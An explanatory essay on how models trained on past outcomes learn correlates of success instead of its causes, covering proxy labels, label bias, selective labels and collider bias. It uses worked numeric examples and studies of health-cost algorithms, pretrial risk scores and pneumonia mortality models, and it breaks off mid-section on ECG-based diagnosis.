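# How models trained on historical outcomes learn the correlates of success instead of success

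## What does a model trained on past outcomes learn to predict?

Many hospitals, employers, lenders and schools now use machine learning to turn records of past outcomes into forecasts, such as which patient will do well, which applicant will make a good employee or which borrower will repay. A journal can also fit a model to past papers and their citation counts, and a software company can fit one to past answers and the marks that graders gave them. Forecasters hope that whatever distinguished past successes will also distinguish future ones. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls this a "leap of faith" because the forecaster must assume that unknown outcomes follow the patterns in the known ones.

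Even when the statistics are sound, a model can fail to learn what produces success. A feature can accompany success in the record without helping to produce it, and the recorded outcome can differ from the one people wanted.

The raw material is a table. Each row stands for one past case, say one person whom a firm hired. Most columns hold features, which are facts available at the time of the forecast, such as years of experience or a former employer. One column holds the label, which is how the case turned out. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it that takes the features and returns a forecast of the label. Training is the search for the numbers that bring the forecasts as close as possible to the labels. With xᵢ for the features of case i, yᵢ for its label, f for the model and ℓ for a measure of error, training looks for the f that minimises the average error over all n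 cases:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure, usually called empirical risk minimisation. They point out that it does not distinguish between features that are essential to the label and features that merely correlate with it.

A flexible enough model trained on plenty of data to minimize average squared error ends up predicting the success rate among past cases with the same features, regardless of why those cases succeeded. Let the label be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and suppose a fraction p of the cases with the same features succeeded. Forecasting q for all of them gives an average squared error of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is lowest when q equals p.

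A model trained on past outcomes learns to predict its label, which is whatever outcome the record holds. The target outcome is what the people who build or use the model want more of, such as health, good work or sound research. The recorded outcome is what the historical data contain and the model trains on, such as cost of care, a manager's rating or a citation count. A recorded outcome that stands in for the target outcome is a proxy label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that cares about job performance, which nobody can observe directly, so its model predicts supervisors' reviews. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the Barocas textbook, describes a hypothetical college that wants scholastic achievement and trains a model to predict grade averages. Admitting the applicants with the highest predicted averages would favour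 students who take easy classes.

The standard check on a model cannot detect this kind of gap. Developers hold back some rows during training and then test the forecasts on them, but these rows carry the same kind of label as the rest. Guerdan and colleagues argue that good results on the held-back rows are not enough to show that the forecasts are valid for the target outcome.

### A constructed example: the club

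In a made-up example, a firm has hired 1,000 people, half of them skilled. Before they were hired, 80% of the skilled people and 20% of the unskilled people belonged to a certain club. On the job, 70% of the skilled and 30% of the unskilled succeed, whether or not they were in the club. The firm records club membership and success, but not skill. We assume for now that it records success correctly.

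| | Club members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 280 of 400 succeed (70%) | 70 of 100 succeed (70%) |
| Unskilled | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) | 120 of 400 succeed (30%) |
| All hires | 310 of 500 succeed (62%) | 190 of 500 succeed (38%) |

Members and non-members of equal skill succeed equally often. But the firm has only the bottom row, where members succeed 62% of the time and non-members 38%. This difference arises entirely because four in five members are skilled, compared with one in five non-members.

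A model trained on this record will correctly forecast 62% for members and 38% for non-members. Its average squared error is 0.236, compared with 0.25 for a model that forecasts 50% for everyone. If the data included skill, the error could fall to 0.21. The forecasts are also useful, because if the firm hires only from the club and nothing else changes, 62% of its hires will succeed instead of 50%.

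Now suppose someone treats the model's forecasts as advice and gets everybody to join the club. Half the workforce is still skilled, and 70% of skilled workers and 30% of the rest succeed, so the overall success rate stays at 50%. But the model now forecasts a 62% chance of success for everyone. Its squared error rises to 0.264, which is higher than if it had ignored club membership.

Real screening tools can pick up features of this sort. Mark J. Girouard, an employment lawyer, told Quartz in 2018 about a client that was vetting a résumé-screening product. An audit found that the algorithm treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the two strongest indicators of job performance. The name can at most correlate with performance, since changing an applicant's name to Jared would not improve his work. The client did not use the tool. This is one lawyer's account of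 one audit, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Seeing a feature and setting it

Statisticians have separate notation for the two questions that the club example raises. P(success | member) is the success rate among people who turn out to be members. P(success | do(member)) is the success rate if someone steps in and makes people members, whatever they would have done otherwise. For the club:

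P(success | member) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(success | do(member)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

The success rates are the same in both sums, 0.7 for skilled people and 0.3 for unskilled people, but the weights differ. Of the people who chose to join, 80% are skilled. Making everyone join brings in the whole workforce, which is 50% skilled.

In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) use the well-known example of storks and births. European regions with more storks tend to have higher human birth rates, so a model can predict births from storks quite well. Using that model to estimate the effect of doubling a region's storks might lead to a recommendation that countries import them. In the paper's terms, a predictive model estimates what to expect for an individual "as-is", while a causal model estimates what to expect after an intervention. The two estimates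 can coincide, but *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that the difference between them has no upper limit in principle, even for arbitrarily small interventions.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. At a second hypothetical firm, everyone is equally skilled, and the club gives its members real training that raises their chance of success from 38% to 62%. If half its 1,000 hires are members, its record can match the first firm's exactly, with 310 successes among 500 members and 190 among 500 non-members. Training on either record produces the same model. Yet getting everyone to join would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 62% at the second firm and do nothing at the first. Stith and colleagues state the general result that no amount of observational data can identify causal effects without further assumptions about how the data came about.

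A record of skill would help, because the firm could then compute the weighted sum above. It would still have to assume that no unrecorded trait affects both membership and success, which Stith and colleagues describe as untestable in practice. Assigning people to the club at random would remove the need for that assumption, but few firms could do this.

### Correlates of success and spurious features

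A correlate of success is any feature that is more common among successes than among failures, whether or not it helps to cause them. Club membership is one, since 310 of the 500 successes were members, compared with 190 of the 500 failures. Skill is another, and it does cause success. A feature can also correlate with success because a confounder causes both, as skill causes both club membership and success. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of bird pictures, where the bird's characteristics determine both its surroundings and the label. Sometimes the feature is a result of success, like a reserved parking space that a firm gives to people it has promoted. In a small sample, a feature may also be more common among successes by chance.

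A spurious feature is a correlate of success that does not cause it, so the link can break when conditions change. This definition combines two ideas that researchers often separate. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers closely in the first round of their review and found that very few relied on causal theory or causal definitions. Machine-learning researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a human would not have used, or that did social harm. Ye and colleagues call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data shift.

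A non-causal correlation can still be stable. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tidal range even though changing the tide would not change the light. Bell and Wang count this link as spurious but also stable and useful. There is a good case for keeping such features when the only goal is prediction. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) says that someone who only wants good predictions from a picture should be open to using the location of a branch in it, but calls the strategy brittle because it would do worse on a picture from somewhere else. Club membership is a much less dependable predictor than the brightness of the night, because people can choose to join a club and have a reason to once employers favour its members.

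Most forecasts of success also inform a decision, so the causal question matters again. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two rules for giving out scarce help. An institution can rank people by how badly they would do without the help, or by how much it would improve their outcome. Suppose one student has an 80% chance of failing with or without tutoring, while tutoring would cut another student's chance from 40% to 10%. A model of risk would rank the first student higher, while a model of effects would choose the second. There can still be good reasons to help the worst-off first, as Liu and colleagues accept, but an institution should make that choice openly.

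An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak or null effects on student success, whereas a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University found a rise of 7 percentage points in graduation. The programmes differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to their forecasts, but a school could not have used predictive accuracy alone to tell which result to expect.

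### Where the goal can be lost

When people use a trained model to get more of an outcome they want, the goal can be lost at five points along the way.

1. The label may differ from the goal, as when an algorithm predicts the cost of patients' care and its users want to know their medical need.
2. Past decisions may have shaped the record, as when pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them more intensively.
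3. The learner may pick features that only accompany success, such as the club.
4. Someone may maximise the score, and the highest scores may belong to cases where score and goal have come apart.
5. The model's decisions may change later records, since a firm that hires only club members stops finding out how non-members would have done.

Several of these appear in systems already in use. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gathers 47 examples of software that predicts something about a person's future and bases a decision on it, and examines eight closely, including tools for hiring, lending and pretrial release. The recurring flaws it lists include labels that don't match the goal, decisions that alter the predicted outcome, people who adapt to the score, and distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it is used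 on. For example, one pretrial risk tool was built on 1.5 million cases, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so courts there detain too many people. The paper concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer shows how they avoid the flaws. That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight cases, and some of the evidence is circumstantial because developers disclose so little, but it seems right to put the burden of proof on developers.

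These faults can occur together. Suppose the first firm doesn't record success correctly, and its managers give a passing review to one in five of the club members who failed. That adds 38 false successes to the 310 real ones, and the model now forecasts a 69.6% success rate for members. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target outcome. Membership still causes none of the success, and a test on held-back rows would confirm the 69.6% because the same managers wrote those reviews.

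Proxy drift is the growth, over time or over training, of the gap between what a model's score tracks and the target outcome. It can happen during training, for instance when developers use one model's score to train a second model, whose outputs then score higher while moving further from what the developers wanted. It can also happen after deployment, when the model stays fixed and the world changes. Suppose applicants learn that the firm favors club members, and the share of unskilled applicants who belong to the club rises from 20% to 50% and then to 80%. If the firm keeps hiring the same mix of skilled and unskilled people, the success rate among members falls from 62% to about 55% and then to 50%, while the model still predicts 62%.

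## How far can the recorded outcome be from the one that was wanted?

In the example of the lenient managers, the record was wrong about 38 people out of 1,000. Real records can differ from the wanted outcome by much more, and a model can still fit them well. An unusually clear case comes from American health care, where researchers could see an algorithm's inputs, its label, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

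### Cost of care in place of need for care

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015.

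The algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending, but the hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. That requires estimating the effect of the care, as in the tutoring example earlier. Health systems commonly assume that the sickest patients benefit most, so they predict need instead of benefit. The developer then used spending as a measure of need. The study tests only the substitution of spending for need.

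Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at any given score.

Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients with a median score went on to have costs of $5,147 a year, and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even an accurate forecast of their costs understates their illness. Making the forecast more accurate would not correct this.

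Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. In a trial they cite, Black patients were more likely to accept recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a White one.

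To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those flagged rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This indicates the size of the distortion, but a better model might not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used illness counts from the year being forecast, which no hospital has in advance.

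To see what a better model could do, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
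|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own label best, but none does badly on the others. A developer comparing the models on overall accuracy would see modest differences, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

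There was a case for predicting cost, because the programme aims partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge accuracy when it compared ten widely used algorithms. However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that these programmes do not lower overall spending. They mostly prevent medical crises, and they raise spending on things like primary care and help at home. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling in a treatment programme can improve a patient's health, the target outcome, while making the label worse by raising the patient's costs.

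Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they don't seem to have corrected much of the score's racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

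The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

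These experiments show how the label changes who gets flagged. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, measured how it changes the errors in the forecasts. They fitted two linear models with the same features and method, one to the logarithm of cost and the other to the number of chronic conditions. They then converted both sets of forecasts into numbers of conditions so they could compare the errors directly.

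The cost model underestimated Black patients' illness relative to White patients' by 0.47 of a condition more than the health model did (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.58). This is a large difference to get from changing only the label, since the average patient had 1.35 conditions. The health model still had a small racial gap of 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap the health model did not have. Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic records that the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy, so their numbers may not match those for the hospital's real patients.

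### When the label is a diagnosis

Spending is clearly different from illness. A diagnosis is also different, though less obviously, since a stroke enters a medical record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises it. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) argues that health data measure neither outcomes nor features perfectly. A model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify the health system's errors.

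People who see doctors readily can appear to have more disease than people who don't, because more of their illnesses are diagnosed. Suppose 1,000 people see doctors readily and another 1,000 avoid them. In each group, 50 people have a stroke during the year, and some of the strokes are mild. Doctors diagnose 45 of the strokes in the first group and 25 in the second. The recorded stroke rate is then 4.5% in the first group and 2.5% in the second, although the true rate is 5% in both.

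Any sign that a person uses care readily, such as a routine cancer screening or an appointment about a blocked nose, will predict a recorded stroke, though neither of these makes a stroke more likely. If a hospital offered preventive treatment to the people with the highest predicted risk, it would favour those who already got the most medical attention.

High blood pressure would predict recorded strokes too, and it does cause strokes. But it is recorded only if someone measures it, so even this feature partly reflects how much care a patient uses. A model that learned from the diagnoses alone could not separate the influence of stroke risk from that of use of care.

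### Errors that more data can and cannot cure

Label errors do different amounts of damage depending on what they vary with. Suppose the label is success or failure, and let p be the true success rate among cases with the same features. Let a be the share of true failures that the record counts as successes, and b the share of true successes that it counts as failures. The recorded success rate r is then

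r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

Label error is uniform if a and b are equal and the same for everyone, as when a clerk reverses one label in ten. It is class-dependent if a and b differ from each other but are still the same for everyone, as with a medical test that misses 30% of true cases, whoever the patient is, and never gives a false alarm. It is feature-dependent if a or b varies with the features, so that the record is less reliable for some people than for others.

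The table applies each kind of error to the club from the first section, where members truly succeeded 62% of the time and non-members 38%.

| | Recorded success, members | Recorded success, non-members |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 62% | 38% |
| Uniform: 10% of all labels reversed | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| Class-dependent: 30% of successes recorded as failures | 43.4% | 26.6% |
| Feature-dependent: half of members' successes recorded as failures | 31% | 38% |

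With enough data, a model will learn the recorded success rates exactly. If recording errors are uniform or depend only on the true outcome, the model will get candidates' chances of success wrong but still rank the candidates correctly, as long as the share of successes recorded as failures and the share of failures recorded as successes add up to less than 1. A correct ranking is enough for an employer who only wants to pick the better candidates.

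An employer that knows a and b can also correct the levels by rearranging the formula to p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b), which gives 0.434/0.7, or 62%, in the class-dependent row. It can't learn a and b from more rows of the same data, but it could estimate them by checking the true outcome in a fairly small sample.

In the feature-dependent row the order has reversed, and more data of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence that non-members do better. A recorded rate of 31% could mean that members succeed 62% of the time and managers overlook half of their successes, or that members succeed 31% of the time and managers record every success. To tell which, the employer would have to check true outcomes separately for members and non-members, and for any other feature that might affect the managers' judgement.

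In both medical examples, the error varies between groups. The shortfall in spending was greater for Black patients, and doctors missed more strokes among people who avoided medical care. Removing the relevant feature from the inputs may not fix this, since the commercial algorithm had the problem even though it never used race.

### Arrest in place of crime

In the United States, judges deciding whether to hold an arrested person before trial often see a score for the person's risk to public safety. Developers train these scores on later arrests or convictions because nobody has a full record of crimes. But arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that measured drivers' speeds from the movement of their phones and found that the number of speeding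 tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the label is a proxy for the wanted outcome, adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting that outcome. Forecasters often recommend including every available feature, on the grounds that training can always give a useless one no weight.

Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If policing raises the chance of arrest but people offend at similar rates everywhere, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. We should therefore expect that person to commit fewer crimes than the other in future, but to be arrested more often because the police will still be there. A model trained on arrests uses the neighbourhood to raise that person's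 score when it should lower it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a criterion based on the signs of two correlations, measured among cases that are alike in the model's other features. Developers should leave out the extra feature if its correlations with the proxy label and the target outcome have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the target outcome. The result concerns average squared error and requires the fuller model's forecast to be linear in the extra feature.

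### Deriving the sign criterion

In the two-feature linear case, let Y be future offending, the target outcome, and Y′ future arrests, the proxy label. The features are X, past arrests, and Z, the level of policing where the person lives. Each variable is measured as the difference from its average.

Part of Z is predictable from X, because people in heavily policed places have more past arrests. Take that part away and call the remainder R, which is uncorrelated with X. The best linear forecast of Y′ from X alone is kX, for some number k. When Z joins the model, the forecast becomes kX + cR, where

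c = Cov(Y′, R) / Var(R)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Var stands for variance. Let d be the weight that R would get if the developers could train on real offending:

d = Cov(Y, R) / Var(R)

The average squared error of the fuller model, measured against real offending, is E(Y − kX − cR)², where E means the average over all cases. Since X and R are uncorrelated, this multiplies out to

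E(Y − kX)² + Var(R) × (c² − 2cd)

The first term is the error of the model that uses past arrests alone, and the second is the change from adding the neighbourhood. The error rises if c and d have opposite signs, because −2cd is then positive, or if d is zero and c is not. When c is positive, the error rises whenever d is less than half of c, so a feature can have the right sign and still make the score worse if arrests exaggerate its importance enough.

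Purely random errors are less of a worry. If arrests equaled offending plus noise unrelated to anything else, c would equal d in the formula, and the change in error would be −c² Var(R), which is never positive. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that extra information helps as long as the proxy differs from the target only by independent noise.

For a constructed example with numbers, suppose past offending and policing are unrelated, and

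future offending = 0.5 × past offending + noise

arrests in each period = 0.5 × offending in that period + 0.5 × policing + noise

The amounts of noise are such that every quantity has a variance of 1. Past arrests then have a covariance of 0.5 with policing, 0.375 with future arrests and 0.25 with future offending. Policing has a covariance of 0.5 with future arrests and zero with future offending. The remainder R is Z − 0.5X, with a variance of 0.75, so

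c = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.375) / 0.75 = 0.417

d = (0 − 0.5 × 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.167

The signs differ, so the criterion advises leaving the neighbourhood out. The errors bear this out:

| Features and training label | Squared error on future arrests | Squared error on future offending | Correlation with future offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests, trained on arrests | 0.859 | 0.953 | 0.25 |
| Past arrests and policing, trained on arrests | 0.729 | 1.188 | 0.08 |
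| Past arrests and policing, trained on offending | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.29 |

Anyone who tested the first two models on arrests would choose the second. But the second model predicts actual offending less accurately than giving everyone the average forecast, which would have an error of 1. It also ranks people less accurately than the first model, with a correlation with offending of 0.08 rather than 0.25.

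In the last row, policing helps predict offending. A model trained on offending itself would give policing a negative weight, because heavy policing accounts for part of a long arrest record. Leaving policing out is only the second-best option, for developers who cannot observe offending.

### Applying the criterion to real records

Developers can calculate c from their data, but d depends on the outcome they don't have. To see how much this matters, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The rearrest data were real, but the researchers had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions.

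The smaller model did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record, while the larger one did better if they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to. The exercise can't show which assumption is true, so the case for leaving out the neighbourhood depends on what criminologists know about policing and crime.

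The health-cost data allow a more direct test because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the released synthetic records to train two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 predictors together, we can't tell from this result which of them made the larger model perform worse.

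### When a proxy is the only label available

Developers may reply that they have no better label. Some crimes never reach the police, and health has no single measure, but insurers already have detailed cost records. Refusing every proxy would also rule out many useful forecasts, and people deciding without them could make worse mistakes. In the health study, even the model trained on total cost was still useful. The top 3% of patients by its score had about three and a half times the average number of chronic conditions.

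These are good reasons to consider a proxy, but they do not show that a particular one is safe to use. Before a score affects anyone, its developer should at least compare it with some independent measure of the target outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that even a sample too small to train a model can help developers compare models with different features.

An overall average is not enough for this check. When Modenesi and colleagues converted the commercial score into a forecast of illness, the forecast averaged 1.35 conditions per patient and the records showed 1.36. But it underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions per patient in the sickest third of the records, and overestimated it among healthier patients. The developer has to take people with similar forecasts and compare their recorded outcomes across the groups and features that might affect the record.

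It also makes sense to train a model on each of several defensible labels and check whether the models select the same people. If they do, the choice of label matters less, although the labels could all share the same flaw. If one model selects a group that is 14.1% Black and another selects a group that is 26.7% Black, the developer should explain the choice of label.

Sometimes nobody can measure the target outcome, as with undetected crime. The developer can state how the record might differ from the truth and test the model under a wide range of such assumptions, as in the felony study. If the best choice of features depends on which plausible assumption is used, the data alone cannot justify the score. Features with no direct bearing on the outcome, such as a person's neighbourhood, need the most caution, because they may add little information and can make the errors worse.

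Even an independent measure may share some of the proxy's faults. The health study counts chronic conditions from diagnoses, so it misses illnesses that no doctor has found. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients than among White patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded one, which was 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients.

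## How do past decisions distort the record of success?

A record can mislead even when its labels are accurate. Deaths and missed court dates are about as clear as outcomes get, but an earlier decision may have changed how a case turned out or determined whether anyone saw the outcome. A model trained on the record then learns about those decisions as well as the cases.

### Asthma and pneumonia

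In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the methods, which learned simple rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model could not have learned these reasons from the data. One of the project's datasets holds 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings, but nothing about the treatment they later received.

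Some made-up numbers show how a forecast can be accurate and still be dangerous. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 95% go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the rest go home, where 25% die. Then

P(death | asthma) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.06

A model that forecasts 6% for asthma patients is right, and a test on held-back patients would confirm it. But a doctor who is thinking of sending someone home needs a different number. If the few who went home were otherwise like the rest, it is

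P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.25

Sending asthma patients home because their risk of death is only 6% would take away the care that keeps it that low, and about four times as many of them would die.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same thing about asthma, they could correct that weight by hand. They could have repaired the neural network as well, but they had no good way to find out what else it had learned. For example, it might have learned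 that pregnancy predicts survival, if pregnant women survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively.

Their caution seems justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. It assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, as well as those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that the lung disease and chest pain patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. In the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they add heart disease to the list and say they believe the original neural network had learned these patterns without anyone noticing.

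Even a doctor's decision to order a test can affect the forecast. The newer model lowered its risk estimate for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can indicate kidney damage, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy.

### When treatment changes the outcome and the record

Treatment can affect both whether an outcome happens and whether doctors record it correctly. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient who might join a programme of extra care. Without the programme, the patient has a heart attack that no doctor diagnoses. If the patient joins, the programme prevents the heart attack, but a doctor diagnoses one by mistake. The record would show a heart attack only if the patient joined, even though joining prevents it.

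They also reanalysed data from the health-cost study. Among patients without high medical need, the cost label wrongly marked 64% of those in the extra-care programme as high-need, compared with 37% of those outside it. Among patients with high need, it missed 13% of those in the programme and 39% of the others. We would expect this pattern if closer supervision raises costs. But the hospital did not enrol patients at random, so some of the difference may come from which patients it enrolled.

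A developer can try to estimate how treated patients would have done without treatment by comparing them with similar patients who went untreated. As in the club example, this assumes that no unrecorded trait affects both treatment and outcome. It also requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If a hospital sent every asthma patient to intensive care, collecting more of its data would not show how such patients do at home.

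### Defendants whom judges jail

Other decisions keep the outcome out of the record altogether. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Such data have selective labels, meaning that they record the outcome only for cases that an earlier decision let through.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court sees whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him, so nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done.

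Judges notice things that the file leaves out, so released and jailed defendants with identical files can differ in risk. If judges relied only on the file, the two groups would be alike on average, and a model could learn about both from the released defendants. Suppose instead that 200 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases the 100 whose families come to court. Ten of them later miss a hearing, while 40 of the 100 in jail would have missed one if released. A model trained on the released defendants forecasts a 10% risk for anyone with this file, although the risk across all 200 is 25%. If the court followed the model and released everyone, it would expect 20 defendants to miss a hearing, but 50 would.

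The missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a model would do better than the judges. We can look up what people did after a judge released them, including those the model would have jailed, but we have no such record for people the judge jailed and the model would have released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) faced this problem in comparing an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges.

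Differences between judges offer a partial way around it. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants, but the lenient judge releases more of them and so leaves more outcomes on record. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. They then let the model jail the riskiest of these until it has released as few people as a stricter judge. They call this method contraction. In a made-up example, each judge hears 1,000 cases:

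| | Released | Jailed | Released defendants who miss a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 100 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 300 | 126 |
| Lenient judge, after which the model jails 200 more | 700 | 300 | 84 |

The last two rows show the same number of people jailed from similar groups, so the drop from 126 missed hearings to 84 comes from better choices about whom to jail. We know every outcome in the last row because the lenient judge released all 700 people in it.

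The lenient judge chose the first 100 people to jail, so the result depends on the judge's choices as well as the model's. The method can't test a policy of releasing more than 900 people, because nobody knows what the 100 jailed people would have done if released. It is also unreliable if some judges get harder cases. Judges may care about outcomes other than missed hearings, such as violent crime, so a model that prevents more missed hearings may not make better decisions overall.

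Missing outcomes distort a model more when judges make good use of information that isn't in the file. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. If other judges are similar, jailed and released defendants with the same file may differ less than in the example of the 200 defendants. But a developer can't assume this, and doctors may well use such information better than judges do.

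### How selection links unrelated traits

Selecting cases by their success can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose there are 400 new companies. Half have a strong product and half have plenty of money, and the two traits are unrelated. A company survives if it has at least one of them.

| | Plenty of money | Little money |
|---|---|---|
| Strong product | 100 survive | 100 survive |
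| Weak product | 100 survive | 100 fail |

Among all 400 companies, half of the rich ones and half of the poor ones have a strong product. Among the 300 survivors, half of the rich companies and all of the poor ones do. The correlation between money and a strong product is zero among all the companies and −0.5 among the survivors. Someone who studied only survivors might conclude that money makes companies careless about their products.

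Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes meet in one result and the data include only cases with that result. The two traits would stay unrelated among the survivors if a strong product multiplied the chance of survival by the same factor for rich and poor companies. But here one trait can make up for the lack of the other, so survivors that lack one are more likely to have the other.

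### Heart disease that doctors found by testing

This kind of bias can make a medical model rank patients the wrong way round. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming the diagnosis requires cardiac catheterisation, which is invasive, so doctors do it only when they already suspect a problem.

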